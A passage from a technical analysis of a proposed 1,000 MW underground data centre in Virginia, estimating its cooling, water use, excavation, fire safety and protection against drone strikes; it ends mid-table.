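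A small data centre putting 1 MW of heat into the same block would take about ten months to warm the ground by one degree, and its owner could draw much of that heat back out in winter to warm buildings. CleanTechnica's *Can Geothermal Cooling Tame Data Centers Energy Appetite* (2025) describes two working systems of roughly this kind. Epic Systems, a medical software company in Wisconsin, drilled more than 6,000 boreholes for a network that cools a 3.5 MW data centre and heats the company's campus in winter. In Amsterdam, the data centre operator Equinix gets 12 MW of cooling from an aquifer, a layer of rock or sand that holds water. Renaissance would produce about 330 times as much heat as Epic's data centre and would need 96 systems the size of Equinix's.

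Boreholes on that scale would not fit. A typical borehole sheds about 50 watts per metre of depth, so 1,150 MW would need 230,000 holes, each 100 m deep. Spaced six metres apart, they would occupy about 2,000 acres, and the ground would still warm from year to year unless something cooled it.

### Cold storage underground

The operator could still use the ground as a thermal store, chilling it in cool weather and using it to absorb heat on hot afternoons. *NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution* (Halusker, 2025) describes a simulation of such a store at a 5 MW data centre in Colorado. Four wells, each 275 m deep, would reach an aquifer, and dry coolers would recharge it with cold water every winter. In summer the store would move 16.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with 2.4 for chillers. The simulated system worked for 20 years and cut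 the cost of cooling from $15 to $5 per megawatt-hour.

Whether a store is feasible at Renaissance would depend on how long it had to last. In the model by Halloran and colleagues, stored water warms from 30°C to 40°C as it absorbs heat. With the same 10°C rise, absorbing 1,150 MW for 12 hours would take about 1.8 million cubic metres of water-bearing rock, a layer 15 m thick under the 30-acre site. This is plausible in the right geology. A store lasting 1,000 hours, enough for most of a summer's hot weather, would need a layer 1.2 km thick under the site, or one 50 m thick under about 730 acres.

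Even the 12-hour store would have to supply 27 cubic metres of water a second. If each well yielded 100 litres a second, which is a good rate, the campus would need about 275 wells to draw the cold water and another 275 to return it. Fitting 550 wells into 30 acres would leave about 15 m between neighbouring wells, close enough for the warm and cold water to mix.

Halloran and colleagues found that 12 hours of cold storage captured nearly all the savings available to the grid. An isolated campus has no grid costs to save, but it could install fewer generators, because under their model's assumptions pumping water through the store would take about 30 MW, while chillers could draw up to 157 MW in the hottest hour. *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (Bersine, 2026) reports an estimate by the National Laboratory of the Rockies that cold storage could cut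 a 1,000 MW Virginia site's annual electricity bill for cooling by 70%, or about $20 million. These results come from computer models, and the laboratory and its partners have only recently begun a project to develop commercial-scale demonstration sites.

In all these schemes, surface equipment has to cool the store again before its next use. Winick and colleagues explain that a chiller or dry cooler does this in mild weather. An underground store therefore changes when the heat reaches the air, but nearly all of it still gets there.

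### Outside air

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the dry coolers warmed the air by 15°C, each cubic metre would remove 18 kilojoules, so removing 1,150 MW would take about 64,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 3 m/s, a typical air speed for dry coolers, that flow would need an opening of 21,200 square metres, or a little over five acres.

Separate openings of this size for intake and exhaust would take up more than ten acres, a third of the site. Dry coolers save some of this space by drawing air in through their sides and blowing it out through the top, but they cannot stand in one solid block, because a square block with five acres of exhaust on its roof would need sides 36 m high to admit enough air. Builders therefore arrange the units in rows with gaps between them or raise them on frames, both of which make the installation bigger.

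Faster air would allow smaller openings, of 1.6 acres each at 10 m/s. But the energy in moving air rises with the square of its speed, so the fans would need more power, and long shafts would add friction. Each extra 100 pascals of resistance (a thousandth of normal air pressure) would add about 11 MW of fan power at 60% efficiency. Bringing the air down to the computers would therefore make little sense when water can carry the heat up. Water could carry the same 1,150 MW at 27 cubic metres a second, through two pipes about 3.4 m across, one for each direction.

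The most likely arrangement is therefore a buried data centre with a large field of fans above it. A designer could hide the coolers from the road by sinking them into a pit, but the top would have to stay open and the hot exhaust would have to rise clear of the intakes. If the coolers drew their own exhaust back in, they would perform as if the day were several degrees hotter. The coolers could also stand outside the 30 acres, at the end of those two pipes. The 30-acre figure would then remain true, as it would with an off-site power plant, but the campus would use more land. A campus with several acres of fans could still be less conspicuous and quieter than a conventional one, as the company promises, but it would be visible and audible.

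The 15°C rise in air temperature is also optimistic for the hottest days. Air cannot leave a dry cooler hotter than the water coming in, so with outside air at 30°C and incoming water at 45°C, the air can warm by at most 15°C, and a real cooler would achieve less. With a 10°C rise, the campus would need 95,000 cubic metres of air a second and nearly eight acres of opening.

Hot weather also raises electricity demand. *Project Phase 1 Report* examined dry-cooled data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Loudoun County, Virginia. For 1,000 MW of heat, cooling used as little as 10 MW of electricity in cold weather, when the dry coolers worked alone, and as much as 300 MW in the hottest hours, when chillers were also running, so total demand could reach 1,300 MW. Halloran and colleagues put the peak for cooling in northern Virginia at 120 to 157 MW, depending on the hours they considered.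 The report's peak may be higher partly because it includes Arizona, where summers are much hotter. An average PUE of 1.15 thus looks achievable with dry cooling, but a 1,150 MW power plant might be too small in the hottest hours.

### Evaporation

Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 MJ, as much heat as warming the same water by nearly 600°C. A cooling tower removes heat this way. It also needs perhaps a third as much air as a dry cooler, because the humid air leaving the tower carries more heat than dry air at the same temperature. A cooling tower would suit a 30-acre site very well if there were enough water.

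Removing all 1,150 MW by evaporation would consume about 15 million cubic metres of water a year. Northern Virginia gets a little over a metre of rain annually, so about 0.13 million cubic metres falls on the 30 acres. If the operator collected all of it, it would last three days. To supply enough water, the campus would need to collect all the rain from about 3,400 acres.

Real data centres use less water than this, as the table shows. Part of their heat leaves in warm air, without evaporating water, and many sites use water only in hot weather.

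| Basis of estimate | Million cubic metres a year | Million gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all 1,150 MW | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| NVIDIA's figure for conventional cooling towers, applied to 1,000 MW of IT load | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's figure for 1,000 MW of IT load | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Rain falling on 30 acres | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Wells are an unpromising source in eastern Virginia. The state's Department of Environmental Quality simulated a new withdrawal of 3 million gallons a day at nine places east of Interstate 95. All nine failed the test for a permit, and one would have affected groundwater levels up to 91 miles away. The largest withdrawal that would have passed was 360,000 gallons a day, in Northumberland County, which the department describes as far from most development. In two counties the limit was below 30,000. The best of the nine sites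 would supply about an eighth of the lowest estimate for a full campus.

The study also has some political significance. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026) reports that the state withheld it for more than six months before releasing it in August. The study recommends giving regulators clearer power to refuse withdrawals where other sources exist. It does not cover the west of the state, where the geology is different. Virginia's legislators have ordered a separate study of groundwater in western Loudoun and Fauquier counties, due at the end of December 2026.

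Reclaimed water, which is treated sewage, is more plentiful. Supplying 10.7 million gallons a day would take the wastewater of about 100,000 people, at 100 gallons each. Reclaimed water usually comes from a public utility, so whether it counts as "municipal water" is debatable. Evaporating it also leaves less water in rivers downstream, because treatment plants normally return it to them. Virginia Conservation Network's *Safeguarding Water Supplies* (2026) warns that clusters of evaporatively cooled data centres can reduce those return flows by 60% at peak times, though the network is an advocacy group and its figure describes a bad case.

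A river could supply the campus more easily. Evaporating 15 million cubic metres a year takes about half a cubic metre a second, a small share of the flow in a large river such as the Potomac. The campus could also pump river water through a heat exchanger and return it 10°C warmer. That would consume little water, but it would withdraw about 27 cubic metres a second and release a lot of heat into the river, which can harm fish. Both methods would restrict Renaissance to sites near large rivers, and the operator would need a plan for droughts. They would also make the company's promise of no water pollution harder to keep, since even a cooling tower produces some waste water when the operator drains off part of the supply to limit salt build-up.

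Flooded coal mines are a more unusual possibility, and Virginia and West Virginia, two of the states the company has mapped, have many of them. *Project Oasis Final Report* (2020) assessed data centre sites in southwest Virginia, some with access to mine water, and drew on an engineering study of using that water for cooling. Such a system would pump cool water out of the mine, pass it through a heat exchanger and return it. At a gigawatt, the mine would have the same limitation as the rock. A million cubic metres of mine water would warm by 10°C after absorbing the campus's heat for only ten hours. Ten million cubic metres would last about four days, unless new water flowed through the mine quickly.

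New rules make evaporative cooling even less attractive. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) sets conditions for new data centres in the eastern groundwater area that complete an application for a state air permit after 1 January 2027. They must show that they have minimised their use of cooling water of any type and use the best available water-saving technology. They may use direct evaporative cooling only alongside an approved method such as air cooling, a closed loop or reclaimed water. A Renaissance campus agreed in early 2027 would probably fall under these rules if it were in that area and needed an air permit. A campus that caused no air pollution might not need the permit, so the rules might not apply to it.

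Rain could still help cool the campus on the hottest days. If dry coolers handled 99% of the year and evaporation handled the rest, the campus would need about 148,000 cubic metres of water a year, slightly more than falls on the site. It would actually need less, because the dry coolers would still remove part of the heat. The operator would have to build large tanks or a reservoir to store the water until summer, but an underground project needs a large excavation anyway. This use of local water fits the company's claims best, and it would reduce the need for chillers when they draw the most power.

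### Heat from the generators

The figures so far cover only the electricity the campus consumes. If the generators are on site, their waste heat has to leave too, and it can exceed the heat from the computers.

A nuclear reactor with 33% efficiency, for example, must produce 3,485 MW of heat to deliver 1,150 MW of electricity. The other 2,335 MW leaves the steam turbine as waste heat. Since the data centre also turns the electricity into heat, the site would have to remove all 3,485 MW, three times the earlier total. Dry coolers that warm the air by 15°C would need 193,000 cubic metres of air a second and about 16 acres of opening, more than half the site. Evaporative cooling would consume 45 million cubic metres of water a year.

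Dry cooling also makes a steam plant less efficient. A turbine gets more work from steam when its condenser is colder, and on a hot day a dry condenser is hotter than a wet one. The plant would therefore lose some output just as the data centre's chillers started up, so an engineer would have to size the reactors to meet demand on hot days.

Gas turbines and fuel cells are easier to cool. At 50% efficiency they would produce 1,150 MW of waste heat, but much of it leaves with the exhaust gas and needs no dry cooler. A geothermal plant would be the hardest to cool, because if it turned 13% of its heat into electricity, it would have to reject about 7,700 MW. Together with the data centre's heat, this would require about 40 acres of air opening, more than the area of the whole campus. Solar panels and wind turbines add no load to the cooling system. Waste heat is therefore another reason to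 put a thermal power plant off site.

Some of the waste heat could be useful. For example, a turbine's exhaust could help cool the computers by driving absorption chillers, which run on heat instead of mechanical power. These would save electricity, but the coolers outside would have to discharge the heat that drove the chillers as well as the heat the chillers removed.

### Data centres that already avoid evaporation

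Operators can already cool a large data centre without a continuous water supply. NVIDIA says its reference design for AI data centres consumes no water, because dry coolers remove the heat and operators fill the loop only once. In favourable climates, this cuts annual use from about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt to almost nothing. Ali Heydari, who directs the company's data centre cooling, says some climates might need chillers for about 1% of the year. NVIDIA sells the servers and has an interest in making them look easy to cool, but the physics supports the basic claim. Dry coolers depend on the temperature difference between the coolant and the outside air, and warmer coolant increases that difference. DCD's *Nvidia launches DSX POD* covers a newer version that the company also promotes as saving water and energy.

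UC Davis' *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* describes a smaller design that, like Renaissance, uses repeated units. Each module fits up to 1.5 MW of computers into two 20-foot shipping containers and needs no outside water. Plastic heat exchangers with very fine channels pass the heat to the air. The university says cooling uses less than 5% of the IT load, which would be less than 50 MW for a 1,000 MW campus. If electrical losses and lighting added another few per cent, the PUE would be below 1.10. But a campus of that size would need 667 modules, and the exhaust from each row would have to disperse without warming the next row's intake air.

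Data Center Frontier's *Wyoming Hyperscale* describes a data centre under construction near Evanston, with a contract for 120 MW of power, that would use an aquifer for cooling. Servers would sit in tanks of cooling fluid, and cool water from the aquifer would carry their heat to an indoor farm before returning underground. The developers expected a PUE of 1.08 and no water consumption. For 1,000 MW of computers, that PUE would mean 80 MW of overhead, about half of what the reference case assumes. However, the site had not yet opened and was much smaller than 1,000 MW.

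Renaissance might sell some of its heat to a greenhouse like the one in that plan. A 30-acre greenhouse, the size planned in Wyoming and the same size as Renaissance, might need 200 watts per square metre on a cold night, or about 24 MW in total. That is 2% of the campus's heat output. District heating could use more in a city, but demand for heat is lowest in summer, when the data centre's heat is hardest to remove, so the owner would still have to build dry coolers for the full load.

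Developers of conventional campuses in Virginia are already adopting closed loops. CommercialSearch's *$17B Data Center Campus Coming to Virginia* reports that EdgeCore plans an air-cooled closed loop to reduce water use. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces CleanArc Data Centers Invests $3 Billion* describes a campus of nearly a gigawatt in Caroline County that will also use closed loops to minimise water use. Where the state tested a withdrawal in that county, a new well could have drawn only 60,000 gallons a day, 2% of the state's estimate for evaporative cooling at 1,000 MW. CleanArc's campus would have about the same power capacity as Renaissance, and its coolers can stand in the open air.

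## Building 1,000 megawatts under 30 acres

Spreading 1,000 MW of IT load across 30 acres gives 33 MW per acre, or about 8 kW per square metre of land. Large conventional campuses have far lower power densities.

| Campus | Capacity | Site | MW per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | 1,000 MW (design target) | 30 acres | 33 |
| Childress, Texas | 1,000 MW (planned) | 270 acres | 3.7 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | about 300 MW | 96 acres | 3.1 |
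| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | about 1,200 MW (planned) | 875 acres | 1.4 |
| Stratos, Utah | 9,000 MW (planned) | 40,000 acres | 0.2 |

Epoch AI, a research group, measured the Memphis and Abilene sites on satellite images. Their capacities are less certain. A common estimate for Colossus, in Memphis, is about 300 MW. The full plan for Abilene is 1,200 MW, and DC Radar's online tracker, *Every data center we're tracking*, lists 590 MW in operation there. The Stratos figures come from Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture*.

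Much of the gap comes from what each site's boundary includes. Epoch AI calculates that Abilene's eight IT buildings take up about 10% of the campus, and Dezeen's *Stratos Hyperscale Data Center by Gensler* describes most of the Stratos land as native landscape, stormwater basins and ecological corridors. Individual buildings are much denser than whole campuses. The main building at Colossus covers 18 acres, so at 300 MW it holds about 17 MW per acre. Two such buildings stacked would match Renaissance, although their coolers and substations would need additional space.

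### Room for the computers

A rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation draws roughly 130 kW, so 1,000 MW would supply about 7,700 of them. Each rack takes up about 0.7 square metres, so all of them side by side would cover less than an acre and a half. With aisles in front and behind, each needs about three square metres, which brings the total to just under six acres. Network and storage racks draw much less power. If a tenth of the IT load went to such racks at 20 kW each, there would be about 11,900 racks in total, on about 9 acres of floor.

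The computers would therefore fill less than a third of one level. Transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps, pipes, corridors and loading bays need far more room. Udinmwen (2026), in *Developer bets $183 million on a downtown 20-story data center*, describes an extreme example, a 20-storey data centre proposed for Kansas City whose designers reserve 18 floors for power and cooling. At that ratio, Renaissance's 9 acres of computer halls would need 88 acres of floor in total, or three levels across the whole site.

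Ordinary data centres suggest a similar answer. Weitz's *Confidential Data Center Campus (Wisconsin)* describes a liquid-cooled AI building with 202 MW on a single storey. Cleanview lists a 98 MW building at Renaissance Tech Park, an unrelated project in Fairfax County. DC Byte gives the floor area planned for the first 300 MW of Data City in Texas. The table scales each to 1,000 MW.

| Building | Capacity | Floor area | Floor for 1,000 MW | Levels on 30 acres | Levels on 20 acres |
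|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 202 MW | 500,000 sq ft | 57 acres | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | 98 MW | 308,308 sq ft | 72 acres | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Data City, first phase | 300 MW | 1,000,000 sq ft | 77 acres | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Two or three levels would be enough if the building filled the entire site. Ramps, shafts and stairs would take some of that space, and a developer might want to set the walls back from the boundary, so three or four levels on 20 acres is more realistic. Even 400 kW racks would reduce the floor area only a little, because the building would still need transformers and pipes for 1,000 MW.

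The size claim is therefore plausible for the computers and the equipment immediately around them. It becomes doubtful only if the 30 acres must also hold the generators and all the coolers.

### Ways to build underground

Contractors usually build large, shallow underground structures by cut and cover. They dig a pit from the surface, build inside it, add a roof and put soil on top. Many metro stations and underground car parks were built this way. Salivio does not report which method The Renaissance System plans to use, but Blackwell's background in deep shoring suggests cut and cover, which also makes the best use of a small site.

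The alternative is to mine a cavern and leave the surface mostly undisturbed. This requires strong rock, and miners have to leave pillars to hold up the roof. If the pillars took half the area, each level would provide only 15 acres, and the campus would need four or five levels with thick rock between them. Taller caverns could hold several floors each, but they would need even better rock.

A few engineers have proposed digging caverns specifically for data centres. The engineering consultancy Arup studied the idea for Hong Kong, where building land is scarce. Digital Engineering 24/7 lists the power supply, diesel fumes and fresh air among the obstacles. DCD's *Underground data centers with Andrew Bourget, Eccus* features a Swiss engineer who has designed a 2 MW data centre tunnel that he says he can dig almost anywhere, even under existing buildings.

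The cheapest method is to reuse an existing mine. Coal seams in Virginia are often less than two metres thick, too thin to fit a standard rack, but limestone mines tend to have higher ceilings. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, regards reuse as the main case in which underground data centres make sense, but notes that few mines are close to a power source and already have the necessary connections. A campus that really generated its own electricity would not need to be near a power source, but it would still need fibre-optic cables.

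### Digging and covering the pit

Two or three levels, each about six metres high, plus thick slabs and two metres of soil on the roof, would need a pit roughly 20 m deep. Its sides would collapse without support. The simplest remedy is to slope them, but in soft soil the slope might have to run 1.5 m outwards for every metre of depth. On a square 30-acre site, 348 m on each side, this would leave only about 21 acres at the bottom.

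Shoring keeps the sides vertical. Crews might set steel beams into the ground every two or three metres around the edge, dig down in stages and fit timber or sprayed concrete between the beams. Bracing one wall against the other with struts would be impractical across 348 m, so the contractor would drill steel anchors through the walls into the ground behind them. These anchors often reach 15 m or more, so the developer would need the neighbours' permission to run them under their land, or would have to shrink the pit.

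Dewatering starts before the pit reaches groundwater. Pumps in wells around the edge lower the water table, and the contractor removes sediment from the water before discharging it. The water table can drop far beyond the site and affect nearby wells. The contractor also has to remove rainwater, and a 150 mm storm would put about 18,000 cubic metres into the open pit.

The foundation is a thick concrete slab, which is there largely to stop the building from floating. If the water table were 5 m below the surface, the bottom of a 20 m pit would be under 15 m of water, which would push upwards with a force of 15 tonnes per square metre. Four metres of concrete, counting the base, the floors and the roof, weighs a little under 10 tonnes per square metre, and two metres of soil adds about 4, so the building would be slightly too light. An engineer could thicken the slab, anchor it to the rock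 or install permanent drains, but the drains would need pumps for as long as the building stood.

Fadilpasic objects that the shell must carry all the soil above it. Two metres of soil weighs nearly 30 times as much as the snow a flat roof in Virginia has to bear, and across 30 acres it comes to about 460,000 tonnes. Supporting it requires heavy beams and closely spaced columns, but this is ordinary engineering. Shachar (2020), in *There's data in them hills*, describes a data centre in Jerusalem beneath five parking levels and a 17-storey building, which together would weigh several times as much per square metre as the soil.

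Waterproofing is harder to get right. Crews wrap the outside of the structure in a membrane, so water presses it against the concrete. The base, walls and roof of a full campus would need about 67 acres of membrane, including every joint and pipe opening. Once the slab is in place, nobody can reach the membrane beneath it, so workers have to seal leaks from the inside, usually by injecting resin into the concrete.

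Finally, the contractor fills the gaps around the walls, spreads soil over the roof in layers and compacts it. Reele, a Schneider Electric executive, told Fierce Network that burying data centres would keep the land above them usable for farming. Two metres of soil is deep enough for most crops, but at Renaissance the coolers would take up several acres, and stairs, shafts and access roads would break up the rest.

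Digging 30 acres to a depth of 20 m means moving 2.4 million cubic metres of earth and rock, which expands by perhaps 30% as it breaks up, to 3.2 million cubic metres. A large dump truck carries about 12 cubic metres, so removing it all would take about 260,000 truckloads. Over 500 working days of ten hours each, a loaded truck would leave nearly every minute, and an empty one would arrive just as often. The concrete would add about 70,000 mixer loads. Keeping soil for the roof would save about a tenth of the earth-moving trips, if the contractor had somewhere to store it.

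Digging only 10 m down would halve the excavation. The contractor could then use about a third of the excavated soil to bank the exposed walls and cover the roof, reducing the number of truckloads from 260,000 to fewer than 90,000. Banks gentle enough to mow would require about seven more acres or a smaller building. Neighbours would see a low hill, which might be acceptable.

### The ground in northern Virginia

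The difficulty of this work would vary over short distances. Much of Loudoun County and western Prince William County lies on red siltstone and sandstone, which heavy machines can often break up without explosives. In places, molten rock pushed into these layers and hardened into diabase, a dense, dark rock that contractors have to blast. Further east, in Fairfax County, many metres of soft, weathered rock often lie above hard schist and gneiss. East of Interstate 95, the ground is mostly sand and clay, and some of the clays slide easily when cut.

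A 20 m pit would reach below the water table almost anywhere in the region. Water flows through sand towards a pit fairly predictably, but in rock it travels through cracks, so one side of the pit can stay almost dry while the other needs constant pumping. The limestone areas around Leesburg would be a poor choice because sinkholes can form there. Drilling test holes across the site would settle most of these questions within months, and a licensee would be unwise to accept a fixed design or price before then.

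Quarries in the area crush diabase for roads and concrete, so a developer who dug through it could sell some of the rock. But blasting would slow the work and annoy the neighbours.

### Water and air inside the building

Once the roof is on, floodwater can enter only through leaks and openings. The designer can raise the entrances and air shafts above any likely flood level and place pumps at the lowest points. On a campus with no grid connection, the pumps would run on the same power plant as the computers, so they would need separate backup power in case a storm stopped the generators.

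The cooling system may be a greater flood risk than the weather. If it held 10,000 cubic metres of water and all of it escaped, the water would be only 8 cm deep across 30 acres but a metre deep if trapped in a hall of 10,000 square metres. Installing automatic valves, raising the thresholds between halls and putting the main electrical rooms on an upper level would limit the damage.

Air quality seems a smaller problem for a modern AI data centre than Fadilpasic suggests in calling it the biggest challenge of building underground. Liquid carries most of the heat from the racks, and room coolers can pass the rest to the same water loop while the air recirculates. Replacing all the air in a 60-acre building every two hours would take about 200 cubic metres a second, which could pass through a 20-square-metre shaft. The dry coolers outside would need more than 300 times as much air. TechTarget's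 *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* also lists humidity control as a drawback, but operators above ground control humidity too. Underground, the operator would have to dry the incoming air in summer to stop moisture condensing on cold walls.

### Fire and escape

Smoke is a more serious problem than stale air. In an underground fire, people escape upwards, the same way the smoke rises, while firefighters have to descend into the heat. There are no windows to break or outside walls to reach by ladder.

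Virginia bases its building rules on the International Building Code, which sets extra requirements when people work more than 30 feet (9.1 m) below the level of the exits. The structure must resist fire, and the building needs sprinklers, smoke control, emergency power and stairs that keep smoke out. If the lowest floor is more than 60 feet (18.3 m) down, the builder must also divide the building into at least two compartments, so people can escape sideways from a fire before they climb. With a base slab 1.5 m thick, the bottom floor of a 20 m pit would be 18.5 m down, just over the limit. A slightly shallower design could avoid the rule, but a building this large would probably have compartments anyway.

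The code also generally limits the walk to an exit to 300 feet (91 m) in a business building with sprinklers. The middle of a square 30-acre building is 174 m from the nearest outside wall, so stairs would have to rise through the middle of the site. At least eight would be needed to keep every point within that distance of an exit, and the usual requirement for a second way out would increase that number. Each would end in a small building on the surface, between the coolers.

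Lithium-ion batteries burn fiercely and give off toxic, explosive gas, so model fire codes generally require large battery rooms to be within about 30 feet of ground level. An isolated campus might need hundreds of megawatt-hours of batteries, which would have to go on the top level or outdoors. Sprinklers are simpler to accommodate. Without a water main, the operator would need tanks holding perhaps 1,000 cubic metres of water, which is small compared with everything else on the site.

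### Replacing the computers

If racks lasted five years, crews would replace about 1,500 a year, or six every working day. A few freight lifts could handle that. A ramp would be slower to use but could take larger loads. At a gradient of 8%, a ramp descending 20 m would be 250 m long and would fit along one side of the site.

The size and weight of future equipment are much harder to predict. In BeBeez's report *Data mining* (2025), Mats Andersson, chief commercial officer of the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, says that within three or four years AI systems may arrive in one piece on skids six metres long, three wide and three high, weighing 35,000 pounds (16 tonnes). Lefdal is preparing with wider doors and stronger floors. Its halls already support racks of 300 kW, and its engineers are designing for 400 kW.

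The ceiling height, column spacing and lift shafts of a buried concrete box are close to permanent, so every later generation of hardware would have to fit them. In a building above ground, an owner who guesses wrong about future hardware can knock out a wall or put up another building next door. It would be sensible to include spare height and oversized openings underground from the start, though the extra height would require a deeper pit.

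### Existing underground data centres

District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026) describes underground data centres as a small but growing niche that depends largely on old mines and bunkers. The main examples are far smaller than Renaissance.

| Site | Capacity | Origin of the space | Cooling | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | 80 MW in use, 400 MW planned | Olivine mine | Fjord water | 1.15, guaranteed |
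| Boyers, Pennsylvania | 15.5 MW | Limestone mine | Underground lake and surface plant | 1.3 |
| Pionen, Stockholm | about 1.5 MW | Wartime bunker | District cooling | No figure |
| Gui'an, China | perhaps 20 MW underground | New tunnels | Outside air | About 1.1 |
| Intacture, Italy | 6 MW | New tunnels in a working mine | Outside air, closed loop | Below 1.25 |

Lefdal is the best evidence that a large underground data centre can work. According to BeBeez, it covers 120,000 square metres, or about 30 acres, across three levels, one of which holds only power and network equipment. The first two phases will provide 200 MW, and a third, on a fourth level, would add another 200 MW. At the density of the first two phases, 1,000 MW would need about 148 acres of floor, or five 30-acre levels at Renaissance. A purpose-built structure could presumably use its space better than an old mine.

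Lefdal is also near a fjord 500 m deep and is connected to the regional grid. Twelve heat exchangers on one level pass up to 90 MW of heat to the seawater. Lefdal Mine Datacenter now advertises a PUE below 1.15, which is believable given the cold seawater but would be harder to match in Virginia.

The records company Iron Mountain runs a data centre about 200 feet (60 m) down in a former limestone mine at Boyers. The mine produced limestone from 1902 until the early 1950s, according to Miller (2026) in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* describes the cooling system, in which pumps lift water from an underground lake to heat exchangers and return it warm. The lake covers 35 acres, more than the whole Renaissance site, yet in 2018 the company added a chiller plant on the surface, partly for reliability and partly to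 save energy in winter. Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* gives the capacity as 15.5 MW in 330,000 square feet. At that density, Renaissance would need 16 levels to reach 1,000 MW. A directory, Data Center Map's *Iron Mountain Data Centers WPA-1*, lists the PUE as 1.3.

Pionen, a data centre about 30 m below Stockholm, is better known for its looks than its size. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof fitted it out in a civil defence bunker that dates from 1943. It came online in September 2008, according to Alger's *The Art of the Data Center* (2012). Miller describes waterfalls, simulated daylight and backup engines from German submarines. The city's district cooling network helps remove the heat, so Pionen depends on equipment elsewhere, as Renaissance might.

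Three other projects dug new space, as Renaissance would have to. The Chinese technology company Tencent built five tunnels into a hillside at Gui'an. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the centre has room for 300,000 servers, with one-sixth of them in the tunnels. Tencent put most of its servers above ground, and the 50,000 in the tunnels would draw 20 MW at about 400 watts each. Government inspectors recorded a PUE of around 1.1 for the centre, where the climate is cool all year.

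The Jerusalem site is closer in form to a buried Renaissance building. It has 14,000 square metres of floor space on four floors, and DCD reports that it lies 50 m down and houses an Oracle data centre. It shows that builders can stack data halls in a deep excavation beneath a heavy load, though Renaissance would need 16 to 22 times as much floor space.

The most useful construction figures come from Intacture. Gpi's *A European First from Italy’s National Recovery Plan* (2026), a release from one of Intacture's owners, says that the builders removed 63,000 cubic metres of rock for 6 MW. They completed the project in just over two years, and Rinnovabili's *A data center inside a Trentino mine* reports that the digging took eight months. At the same 10,500 cubic metres per megawatt, a 1,000 MW campus would require 10.5 million cubic metres of excavation, more than four times the 2.4 million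 cubic metres in the 20 m pit. The two main tunnels account for less than half of the rock removed at Intacture, and much of the rest was presumably dug for access and services. An open pit wastes less space, but the comparison suggests that 1,000 MW would be a tight fit.

Free cooling covers about 75% of the year at Intacture, where the rock stays at about 12°C, but the owners credit the Alpine location as well as the rock. The good results at these sites come from cold seawater, a lake or a cool climate, so none of them is evidence that burial alone produces a low PUE.

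### What it means to dig a new space

A company that moves into an old mine gets its space almost free, because miners dug it to sell the material they removed. It can also inspect the walls, measure the leaks and see how well the roof has held up over the decades. Renaissance's licensees would have to pay for the excavation and learn about the ground as they dug. Intacture had some of both advantages, because the mine's owner knew the rock and, according to Rinnovabili, uses the excavated dolomite in building materials.

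A retired quarry might give a Renaissance licensee similar benefits. Northern Virginia has several diabase quarries, some much deeper than 20 m, and a developer who built on the floor of an old one could avoid most of the digging and truck traffic. Few would be available, because quarries fill with water when the pumps stop and other users may want them as reservoirs. The Renaissance System has not said whether its mapping includes any quarries.

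Fadilpasic and TechTarget both object that underground data centres are hard to expand. Intacture's builders dug an extra tunnel in advance to allow for expansion, 9colonne reports. Under Renaissance's modular plan, the contractor could instead dig one pit at a time and use soil from each to cover the previous one. A first module with 100 MW of IT load would cover three acres at the target density and require excavating about 26,000 truckloads. Even this module would need nearly four times as much excavation as Intacture and would hold more computing than Lefdal has in use today. The contractor would then have to dig the next pit beside running servers while carefully limiting blasting and vibration.

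## Protection against drones, electromagnetic pulses and storms

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to governments and companies. Another AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported its enemy's military. The Renaissance System launched its design less than eight months later, promising protection against drones.

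*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged the structures, disrupted the power supply and in some cases set off fire suppression, which caused further damage from water. A drone that landed nearby damaged the Bahrain site. Chan notes that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but do not protect against missiles.

AWS expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that at the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months. By then Iran had hit the sites several times with missiles and drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone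 and missile attacks*.

Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

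### What soil and concrete stop

Soil absorbs blast and stops fragments, and a thick concrete roof spreads the remaining load. The Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, carries roughly 50 kg of explosive. If one exploded on the surface, it might leave a crater about a metre deep in firm ground, so two metres of soil above a thick roof would probably keep the explosion out of the halls.

Larger weapons could reach the roof. Crater depth grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so a 500 kg warhead would dig about twice as deep. Bombs with hardened cases can pass through several metres of soil and concrete before they explode. The Renaissance System does not specify what size of weapon its design should withstand.

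The coolers would give off 1,150 MW of heat, so an enemy could still easily find the buried campus with an infrared camera.

### What stays exposed

A buried hall still depends on equipment at the surface, including several acres of coolers if the campus uses outside air.

| Part | Effect of a successful hit | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
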